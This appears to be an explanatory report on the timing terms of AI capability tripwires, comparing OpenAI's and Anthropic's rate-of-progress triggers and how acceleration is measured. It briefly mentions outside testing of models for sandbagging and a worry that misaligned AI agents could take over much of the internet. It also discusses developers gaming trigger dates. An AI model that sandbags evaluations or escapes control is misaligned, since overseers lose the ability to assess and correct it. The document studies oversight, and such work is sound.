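# Duration, measurement windows and start dates in AI safety tripwires

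## What is a capability tripwire, and which of its terms concern time?

A capability tripwire is a condition that an AI developer sets in advance. Once it is met, the developer must respond in a stated way, for instance by guarding a model more closely or halting work on it. Developers publish their tripwires in documents known generally as scaling policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers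 to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks its signatories for "measurable" risk tiers.

A tripwire's time-related terms include how long a threshold must stay exceeded, the measurement period, and the day from which a deadline runs. These terms can determine whether the tripwire fires at all and how late it does.

### The if-then promise

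Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the first proposals for scaling policies, explained the form of a tripwire commitment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. In his example, X is the ability to give advice good enough that a malicious amateur with perhaps $50,000 and six months would have a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and it must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do this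 should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Promising early is attractive because people need not agree on when the danger will come. Someone who expects the capability next year would expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has committed to little more than running tests. Since the tests are usually easier than the real task, Karnofsky also allowed for a buffer, so that the response begins when a model nears the capability, before it clearly has it.

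Anthropic's promise has since weakened. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025, led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, which appeared in February 2026 without the earlier implied commitment to pause if safeguards fell short. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argued that one company's pause does little good while its rivals carry on, and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. Some readers had understood the policy very differently, and one objected in the comments that a company has committed itself to nothing if it can rewrite the condition at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such promises to work through regulation. The 2024 primer had already included a sample "escape clause" for the case where a less careful competitor gets close to building more capable models.

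Anthropic revised its capability thresholds in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy but did not abolish them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that the new version drops radiological and nuclear risks and replaces two earlier thresholds with a single one for automated AI research. Reaching that threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on a published safety roadmap, and some of the stronger safeguards are now recommendations to the whole industry. The policy therefore still raises the question of when Anthropic has crossed a threshold, though crossing one now has fewer consequences.

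### Abilities and speeds

Most tripwires concern what one model can do. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six, covering weapons, hacking, persuasion and research on AI. The last has two versions. The first is AI that can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost. The second is a rate trigger, a tripwire defined by the speed of progress, and it applies to AI that "by any mechanism" dramatically accelerates progress compared with 2022–2024.

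Karnofsky wanted such a tripwire because of a possible feedback loop. If a model can do a top researcher's work, running many copies could be like adding hundreds of thousands of researchers to a field whose leading teams have a few hundred each. Dangerous abilities might then arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. This was a hypothetical scenario in 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He called for coordinated limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assessed their letter and found empirical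 support for the claim that full automation is approaching, but judged that the amount of acceleration it will cause is much less well understood. That uncertainty is a fair reason to measure the speed of progress directly instead of inferring it from what a model can do.

A tripwire based on speed needs additional timing terms. A developer can test a model for an ability in one session. Somebody still has to choose the day and decide how often to repeat the test, but the result describes the model as it was then. Speed is change divided by time, so measuring it takes observations on two dates, and "twice as fast" also requires an earlier speed for comparison. The choice of dates and earlier period partly determines the result.

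Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposes an example in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). A laboratory would pause, unless strong protections are in place, if it made three years' worth of software progress within 18 months and AI was plausibly the cause. Software progress means improvement from better algorithms, data and tools, without more computing power, and a year's worth is defined by the pace of 2020–23. If a laboratory halved the computing power it needed to train a given model every year during that period, three years' worth would be three halvings, an eightfold reduction. The laboratory would measure its progress every two months. If AI was very likely the cause, the threshold would be one year's worth in six months, or one halving. Both thresholds represent twice the earlier pace, but the second can be reached a year sooner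 because it requires only six months of progress at that rate.

### The parts of a timing clause

In a simple invented example, a developer promises to stop training larger models if there is "AI progress at twice the baseline rate for three consecutive months".

| Part | Meaning | In the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The quantity the tripwire watches | "AI progress", which could mean falling training costs, rising test scores or something else |
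| Level | The value that counts as too high | Twice the baseline rate |
| Baseline | The earlier rate used for comparison | Open; perhaps the average of 2020–23 |
| Reading | One measurement of the metric | One estimate of the current speed |
| Measurement window | The period whose data go into the measurement | Open; the past month, or the past six |
| Duration condition | How long the level must stay exceeded | Three consecutive months |
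| Test date | The day of a reading | Open; a fixed day each month, or a day of the developer's choosing |
| Start date | The day or event from which the time runs | Open; the first high reading, or the day someone reports it |
| Determination | The formal decision that the tripwire has or has not been crossed | Open; the chief executive, the board or an outsider could make it |
| Response | What the developer must then do | Halt the training of larger models |
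| Reset | The conditions that end the tripwire's effect | Open; perhaps three months back below the level |

The quoted words specify the level and the duration but leave almost everything else to whoever applies them. Even the duration is not fully definite, because its effect depends on the measurement window. If each monthly reading summarises the previous six months, three high readings in a row draw on eight months of data, and the first and third share four of those months, so the three are far from separate confirmations. Davidson's trigger needs only one reading above the threshold, because its measurement window is long enough to include the waiting period.

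Anthropic's latest promises show how differently developers can treat these terms. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company promises not to use each new model that advances the frontier for research on improving AI during the "first 14 days after training", as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström, a critic of the company, finds 14 days absurdly short. The promise is fairly complete, with a length and a starting event, although someone must still decide when training has ended and which models advance the frontier. Amodei makes a much larger promise in the same essay. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", a passage reproduced in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.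 This promise has a response and an implied decision-maker but no metric, level or date, and an outsider could never establish that its condition had been met.

### Why wait, and what waiting costs

Without a duration condition, a developer would have to act on the first reading above the threshold, even if the true value was below it. Such false alarms can happen because an estimate of one month's progress depends on which models happened to appear that month and which tests the evaluators ran. A false alarm is expensive if the response is a halt, and it may lead people to take the next alarm less seriously.

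One-off jumps cause a different problem, because the measurement is correct. Suppose a laboratory that normally halves its computing needs once a year discovers a trick that halves them in a single month. Its speed in that month is at least twelve times the baseline, and a month later it is back to normal. An alarm could be called false because the sustained speed never changed, but the models now take less computing to train, and anyone worried about that would not call the jump a fluke. On Davidson's 18-month test, the laboratory would show roughly two and a half halvings, short of the three that would trigger a pause. It would cross the threshold on his six-month test, which helps explain why he accepts the shorter window only with stronger evidence that AI is behind the speed-up.

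Waiting causes detection delay, the time between the true crossing and the moment the tripwire fires. If software progress doubled overnight and stayed there, Davidson's long window would need the full 18 months to register it. A given delay also matters more when progress is faster, since three months at double speed bring six months of progress at the old pace, and three months at triple speed bring nine. Davidson concedes that his trigger would give little warning of a sudden acceleration, so he pairs it with a test of whether AI can carry out a set of AI research tasks by itself. This second trigger measures ability and needs no waiting period. Amodei worried in September 2026 that misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, a three-month duration condition would use up between a quarter and a half of the time available.

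### Gaming, honest error and vague words

Gaming means changing the timing, form or measurement of an activity to avoid a trigger without reducing the risk that the trigger stands for. Under the invented clause, a developer with two high months in a row could hold back a finished model until after the third test date, because one low reading resets the count to zero. It could also keep using a test on which its models already score near the maximum, so that further progress barely changes the score. A developer that slowed its research for a month would also reset the count, but that is not gaming, even if the risk returns a month later.

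Honest error can look much like gaming from outside. Evaluators may underrate a model because they prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, and they may overrate one that has memorised similar problems, as the Carnegie Endowment primer notes. Low readings can come from weak prompting or from gaming by a developer with something to lose, so a string of them proves little about motive.

A third problem is disagreement over vague words, which better measurement cannot resolve. Two people can accept every number and still differ on whether an acceleration is "dramatic". Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", from OpenAI's framework, did no harm while models were plainly far from the threshold, but would leave much room for interpretation once they were closer. Gaming is also hardest to prove when terms are vague, because a self-serving reading of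 a vague term is still a possible reading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained of vagueness in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his review of the first version, and separately warned that the framework "relies upon honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". A tighter definition would reduce the vagueness but would not prevent gaming, since people can game precise metrics too.

The temptation to adjust the test date is greatest near the threshold, because crossing it triggers the full response at once. A developer measured at 1.2 times the baseline has no trigger to avoid, and one measured at four times could not plausibly avoid it by changing the date. At 2.05 times, just above the threshold, a week's postponement may decide whether the developer halts. The uncertainty in the measurement is larger than the distance to the threshold, so it is hard to show that the postponement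 was not routine.

Karnofsky wrote that at Anthropic, where reaching the higher thresholds could mean a costly pause or slowdown, he saw "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. He was also defending the removal of the pause commitment, which his account supports. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive, but they are relaying Anthropic's reasoning, so they don't independently confirm his account. Still, insiders rarely volunteer that their own risk assessments are under such pressure.

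In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a higher tier of safeguards, because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company acted despite this uncertainty, and it could build the safeguards while continuing its business. In his account, by contrast, the pressure to find that a threshold had not been crossed came with thresholds that might have stopped the company for years. Distance from a threshold therefore probably matters less when crossing it would cause the company little disruption.

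## What do AI developers' frameworks say about pace and duration?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rate triggers in their scaling policies. OpenAI would act once a fivefold acceleration had lasted "several months". Anthropic's trigger is a doubling and has no duration condition, although a footnote about three model generations could easily be mistaken for one.

### OpenAI's fivefold acceleration

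Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The Critical threshold is the full automation of AI research, at which point OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

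OpenAI gives two signs of full automation, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model "causing a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). The model must do this "sustainably for several months".

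Four weeks at five times the speed implies about twenty weeks at the old speed. OpenAI doesn't say which events those twenty weeks separate. They could be the time between releases or between the ends of training runs, and the two will differ if a company delays releasing finished models. OpenAI also gives no way to tell whether a later improvement is as large as the one from o1 to o3.

The phrase "sustainably for several months" could mean either that the pace has already held for several months or that it could continue that long. The second reading fits the threshold's wording about what a model "is capable of", and would let OpenAI act after a single four-week generation if it expected more to follow. The first, stricter reading is more natural because OpenAI calls this a "lagging" indicator, which a forecast would hardly be.

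Under the stricter reading, three months at four weeks per generation would include about three generations. After the first, OpenAI would probably switch the work to the new model, so no single model would cause fast progress for several months. OpenAI presumably means the whole line of models, but it wrote the threshold for one. It also doesn't specify whether a seven-week generation in the middle would restart the count or only lower the average pace.

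The leading indicator has no duration condition, so OpenAI could halt at once if it concluded that it had a superhuman research agent. The framework contains no test for that conclusion. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed "building an automated AI researcher" under the first of the company's three main goals. An automated researcher need not be superhuman, but a company that builds one will soon have to decide whether it is superhuman.

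OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The halt would also last until OpenAI itself has specified safeguards of a Critical standard. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

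The wording of the April 2025 clause may change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite. The announcement offers no new text on self-improvement, and two weeks later OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to its newest model in *Path to Astra*. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the clause remains in place.

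OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model, including through self-improvement, into three tiers according to what the model can do. The top tier includes models that can work autonomously for "extended, sustained periods of time". This phrase refers to how long the model works, not how long any acceleration lasts, and none of the tiers depends on the speed of progress. The fivefold test therefore seems to exist only in the voluntary framework.

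### Anthropic's doubling, from version 2 to version 3.4

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024, and in March 2025 it made "dramatic acceleration" a separate level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes a number. The metric was effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. Anthropic would count the threshold as reached if it "observed or projected" that the world's most capable model was gaining two years' worth of effective compute in one year. A year's worth meant the average for early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic estimated from three yearly growth factors:

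4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after the main training run) ≈ 35

This growth compounds, so two years of it is 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic gave as roughly 1,000. The last factor was an informal estimate. If Anthropic had estimated it at 2, the threshold would have been about 550, and at 4, about 2,200.

Anthropic described this level as a model's ability to cause acceleration, but the test counted growth from any source. A large enough rise in spending on chips would have met it without any help from AI. A rival's model could also have met it, because the test tracked the best model in the world rather than Anthropic's own.

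Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped effective compute and the figure of 35. Anthropic would now act when it determined that a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. The baseline years stayed the same, but Anthropic had to judge a model's ability instead of trying to measure a growth rate.

Readers soon found that the new sentence could mean either that a model doubles researchers' output or that it doubles the speed at which AI improves. In April, with version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant the speed of improvement in aggregate AI capabilities. It presented this as a clarification, but doubling the speed of improvement can be much harder than doubling researchers' output, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

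Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be current. Anthropic now treats the threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically. For this case, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration if it continued.

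In a footnote's illustrative example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. With the 2025 estimate of 35-fold growth as the baseline, doubling the rate would mean 1,225-fold growth, about fifteen times as much. Anthropic no longer commits to a baseline figure.

### What the three generations measure

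The current rate of progress must be double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be double the fastest "extended" progress that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, where extended means "Over at least three model generations". The three-generation minimum therefore applies to the observed baseline and does not determine how long the doubling must last.

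Averaging the baseline over three generations makes the tripwire fire earlier, whereas requiring the doubling to last for three generations would make it fire later. Suppose that three generations of equal length, before AI helped much, brought progress at rates of 10, 10 and 16. Their average is 12, so the tripwire fires at a rate of 24. If a single generation could serve as the baseline, the fastest would count and the tripwire would fire at 32.

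Anthropic does not have to wait for a doubling to happen, because it can act on one it expects. The closest thing to a duration condition is the requirement that the trend should point to even greater acceleration. This lets Anthropic set aside a one-off jump by looking at its cause, which is quicker than waiting to see whether the pace holds. The drawback is that the outcome depends on a forecast by Anthropic, which has a stake in it.

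The comparison with past progress resolves a case raised in discussions of the earlier wording. Suppose the fastest extended progress without AI help was ninefold growth a year. Chips then become scarce, and progress would fall to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the speed of progress, because ninefold growth would otherwise take two years. Anthropic says in its changelog that this would not cross the threshold, because the overall rate is no higher than before and there is a good argument that it will stay level. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect a runaway feedback loop, as Anthropic says it is. But the company could come to depend on AI for half the speed of its progress without triggering the acceleration test. Anthropic admits in the same entry that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

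The new baseline also has no dates. The earlier one was AI progress from 2018 to 2024, which anyone could look up before arguing about the estimate. Under version 3.4, someone must first decide when AI contributions to research became significant, and Anthropic does not say when that was. It also does not define a generation, so it is unclear whether the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would count as one.

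Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final determination on each risk report. These reports come out every three to six months and must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive them afterwards. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and its public version has significant redactions, but they only comment on it.

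Crossing the threshold can still delay Anthropic's work. Anthropic promises that if it has a model past the threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise to cover the case where all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

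### The LessWrong critique of OpenAI's clause

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum read by many AI safety researchers, argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is triggered too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress at the old pace, and that nobody can measure whether its conditions hold. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, named a metric for comparing releases, or said how many months "several" means.

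The complaints about "several months" and about generations are both plainly right. The post goes further and suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the measurement error. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast training algorithms improve, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A threefold range would not by itself hide a fivefold change, so the argument depends mainly on gains made after the main training run, which the post says researchers measure even less precisely.

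The post dismisses the leading indicator as too late a warning, because by then a model would already do research better than the best humans. It also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. According to the post, outside organisations took part in the biological and cybersecurity testing reported for GPT-5.5, and another tested for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests). Self-improvement was the only tracked area with no outside evaluator. Self-certification may be the most serious objection, because vague terms do more harm when only the company that would have to halt interprets them.

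OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than that developer. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI also assesses this condition itself. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision in a footnote.

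The post contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. In OpenAI's example, a twofold threshold would be reached when a generation takes ten weeks rather than four, so it would trigger much earlier. But crossing OpenAI's threshold triggers a halt, while crossing Anthropic's mostly leads to security projects, monitoring and reports. A developer can more easily accept an early trigger when the response is less disruptive.

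As a replacement, the post proposes a halt once an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Two months is the post's rough estimate of how long a good researcher takes to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The post concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary but defends the principle of committing to a concrete one.

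This proposal would remove the duration problem by replacing the rate trigger with a test of ability. It would be clearer than the present clause, but evaluators would need tasks that take people months, and nobody would be measuring the speed of progress. A laboratory could accelerate sharply by using many agents that each work well for only a week.

### The case for leaving the terms open

Anthropic's revisions are probably the best argument against fixing every term in advance. The company changed its definition of acceleration three times between February and July 2026, and two of those changes addressed questions that came up only after publication. If it had committed to the 2025 text, a surge in chip purchases could now set off its tripwire.

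Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024 because predefined tests might miss new risks or prove too conservative, and because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In version 3.0 it added that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that would show whether a threshold had been passed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of that version. Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

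Vague terms can also let a developer act sooner. With "several months" in the clause, OpenAI could halt after two alarming months. If the clause required six, anyone inside the company who opposed a halt could insist on waiting four more months. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, so it might also interpret a vague duration cautiously.

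The same freedom also lets developers delay, which weakens this argument. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic is a reason to doubt that developers will usually use their discretion cautiously when the response is a halt.

The argument is also much stronger for some terms than for others. Nobody has an agreed measure of AI progress, so a developer that leaves its metric partly open may simply be honest about the state of the science. The argument is weaker for the length of "several months". The best number depends on how noisy the measurements are, but OpenAI could set a maximum wait today and keep the right to act earlier, which would preserve the flexibility that helps safety. It could also name the event that starts the period. Neither company has done so for its rate trigger.

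### The rate triggers compared

| Term | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Calendar time per generational improvement; **size of a generation undefined** | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | "AI progress"; **measure undefined** | Aggregate AI capabilities; **measure undefined** |
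| Level | One fifth of the earlier time | Two years' growth in one, roughly 1,000-fold | Two years' progress in one | Double the earlier rate |
| Baseline | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Average of early 2018 to early 2024, about 35-fold a year | 2018–2024; **rate not stated** | The higher of the expected rate and the fastest over at least three generations, both without significant AI help; **years and "generation" undefined** |
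| Duration | "Several months"; **number undefined** | None; growth over one year, observed or projected | None; a judgement of what a model could do | None; an expected doubling is enough |
| Start date | **Undefined** | **Undefined** | **Undefined** | **Undefined** |
| Decider | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

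## Can the pace of AI progress be measured well enough, and against what baseline?

Anthropic's trigger fires when AI progress is twice as fast as before, but the company doesn't name a metric for measuring this, and evaluators have several to choose from. A metric should at least let them distinguish progress at 1.8 times the baseline rate from progress at 2.2 times, so its margin of error (half the width of a 95 per cent interval) has to be below 0.4 times the baseline rate. This standard is lenient, because a developer measured at 1.9 times the baseline could still be above or below the threshold.

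### METR's time horizon

The best-known metric is probably METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They estimated each model's time horizon by assuming that a task gets steadily harder for a model as the logarithm of the human time rises.

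Progress on this metric is usually reported as a doubling time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. By these estimates, progress in 2025 was about 1.4 times as fast as in 2024 and 1.6 times as fast as the historical rate.

The estimates become much less certain once a model can do most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the interval was wide because the test suite was nearly saturated. It had few very long tasks, and METR more often had to guess how long those would take a human.

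The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the historical pace. At 1.8 times that pace, the horizon would double 3.1 times in a year, and at 2.2 times it would double 3.8 times. The difference after a year is only 0.7 of a doubling, while the margin on Opus 4.6 was about 1.8 doublings. Even if an earlier model's horizon were known exactly, an evaluator comparing it with a measurement this uncertain would need more than two and a half years between the two to tell these paces apart.

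A trend through many models is more reliable, because much of the error affects all of them alike. If METR's human times are all 50 per cent too long, every horizon shifts by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. With an error of 10 per cent, 1.8 and 2.2 could only just be told apart, and there are other sources of error. For instance, if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are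 getting harder to measure".

Equal gains in time horizon can differ greatly in difficulty, and adding more tasks would not fix this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A developer that made the easier jump in one year and the harder one in the next would have accelerated sharply in terms of the difficulty it overcame, but its pace measured in doublings would not have changed.

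The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those of the Celsius scale. If so, "twice as fast" means little until a developer names the scale, and Anthropic's "aggregate" capabilities are not a scale.

### The Epoch index and the length of the window

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one test because it combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude Fable 5, which set a new record in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

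Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year, so progress became 2.3 times as fast. Another Epoch AI analysis of the same index splits the record by date and finds that progress became 1.9 times as fast in April 2024. Only the first result would exceed a threshold of two.

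Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four metrics. Three metrics, including the ECI and the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as earlier ones. However, several curves fitted well, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth metric, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training, so they may overstate the acceleration in AI as a whole.

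The estimated slope also depends heavily on the measurement window. For each period, the table gives the slope of a straight line from the first to the last record-setting model in Epoch's data.

| Period | Length in days | Points a year | Multiple of the 14-point trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April to 9 June 2026 | 47 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| 7 October to 11 December 2025 | 65 | 26.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 March to 9 June 2026 | 96 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
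| 7 October 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 245 | 18.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 June 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 364 | 15.0 | 1.1 |
| 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026 | 635 | 14.9 | 1.1 |

An evaluator looking back two months from December 2025 would have measured progress at nearly twice the trend rate, but one using a slightly shorter window six months later would have measured less than half the trend rate. Much of this difference probably comes from when companies released their models. No model that Epoch lists for the seven weeks after Fable 5 beat its score, so a window covering only those weeks would show no progress. The 245-day window gives a higher figure than the 364-day one mainly because it starts just before the burst of progress in late 2025.

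Measurements over longer windows are steadier but still have a margin of error. If the errors in the two end scores are independent, the gain over the 364 days is uncertain by about 5 points either way. With a baseline of 14 points a year, progress at 1.8 and 2.2 times the baseline would differ by 5.6 points after a year, so an evaluator could tell them apart after about eleven months. With a baseline of 6 points a year, the same comparison would take about two years. Fitting a line through every model's score would shorten these periods, while uncertainty about the baseline would lengthen them.

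### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic uses AECI, its own version of the Epoch index, to judge how fast its models are improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up rose in the autumn of 2026. It was at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document released with the model) and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. Adding more unreleased models raised it to about 1.9 times.

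METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, estimated that Anthropic has improved its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Both 1.8 and 2.2 fall well within that interval. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

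Twelve months of data left a margin of about 0.65. The error of a fitted line normally shrinks a little faster than its window grows, so reducing the margin to 0.4 would take a total of about 17 months. It would take longer if much of the uncertainty lies in the baseline, which data from new models would not reduce. More data also would not settle which models to count. dprkay (2026) refitted the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit quite well with a single jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which would be below the threshold. METR rejected the idea that there was only a jump, but dprkay's version also includes an acceleration.

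METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it.

The estimate's closeness to two has already affected what Anthropic told the public. Its August 2026 Risk Report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section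 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. These are defensible descriptions of an estimate near 1.9 with a wide margin of error. But Anthropic's clause also covers a doubling that the company expects, so an estimate just below two and rising should probably have been enough.

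### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed a different kind of measurement. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it is reading. Perplexity is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words that come next. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that training better predictors is the main source of AI's intelligence, and wanted a shared metric on which the industry could base safety standards.

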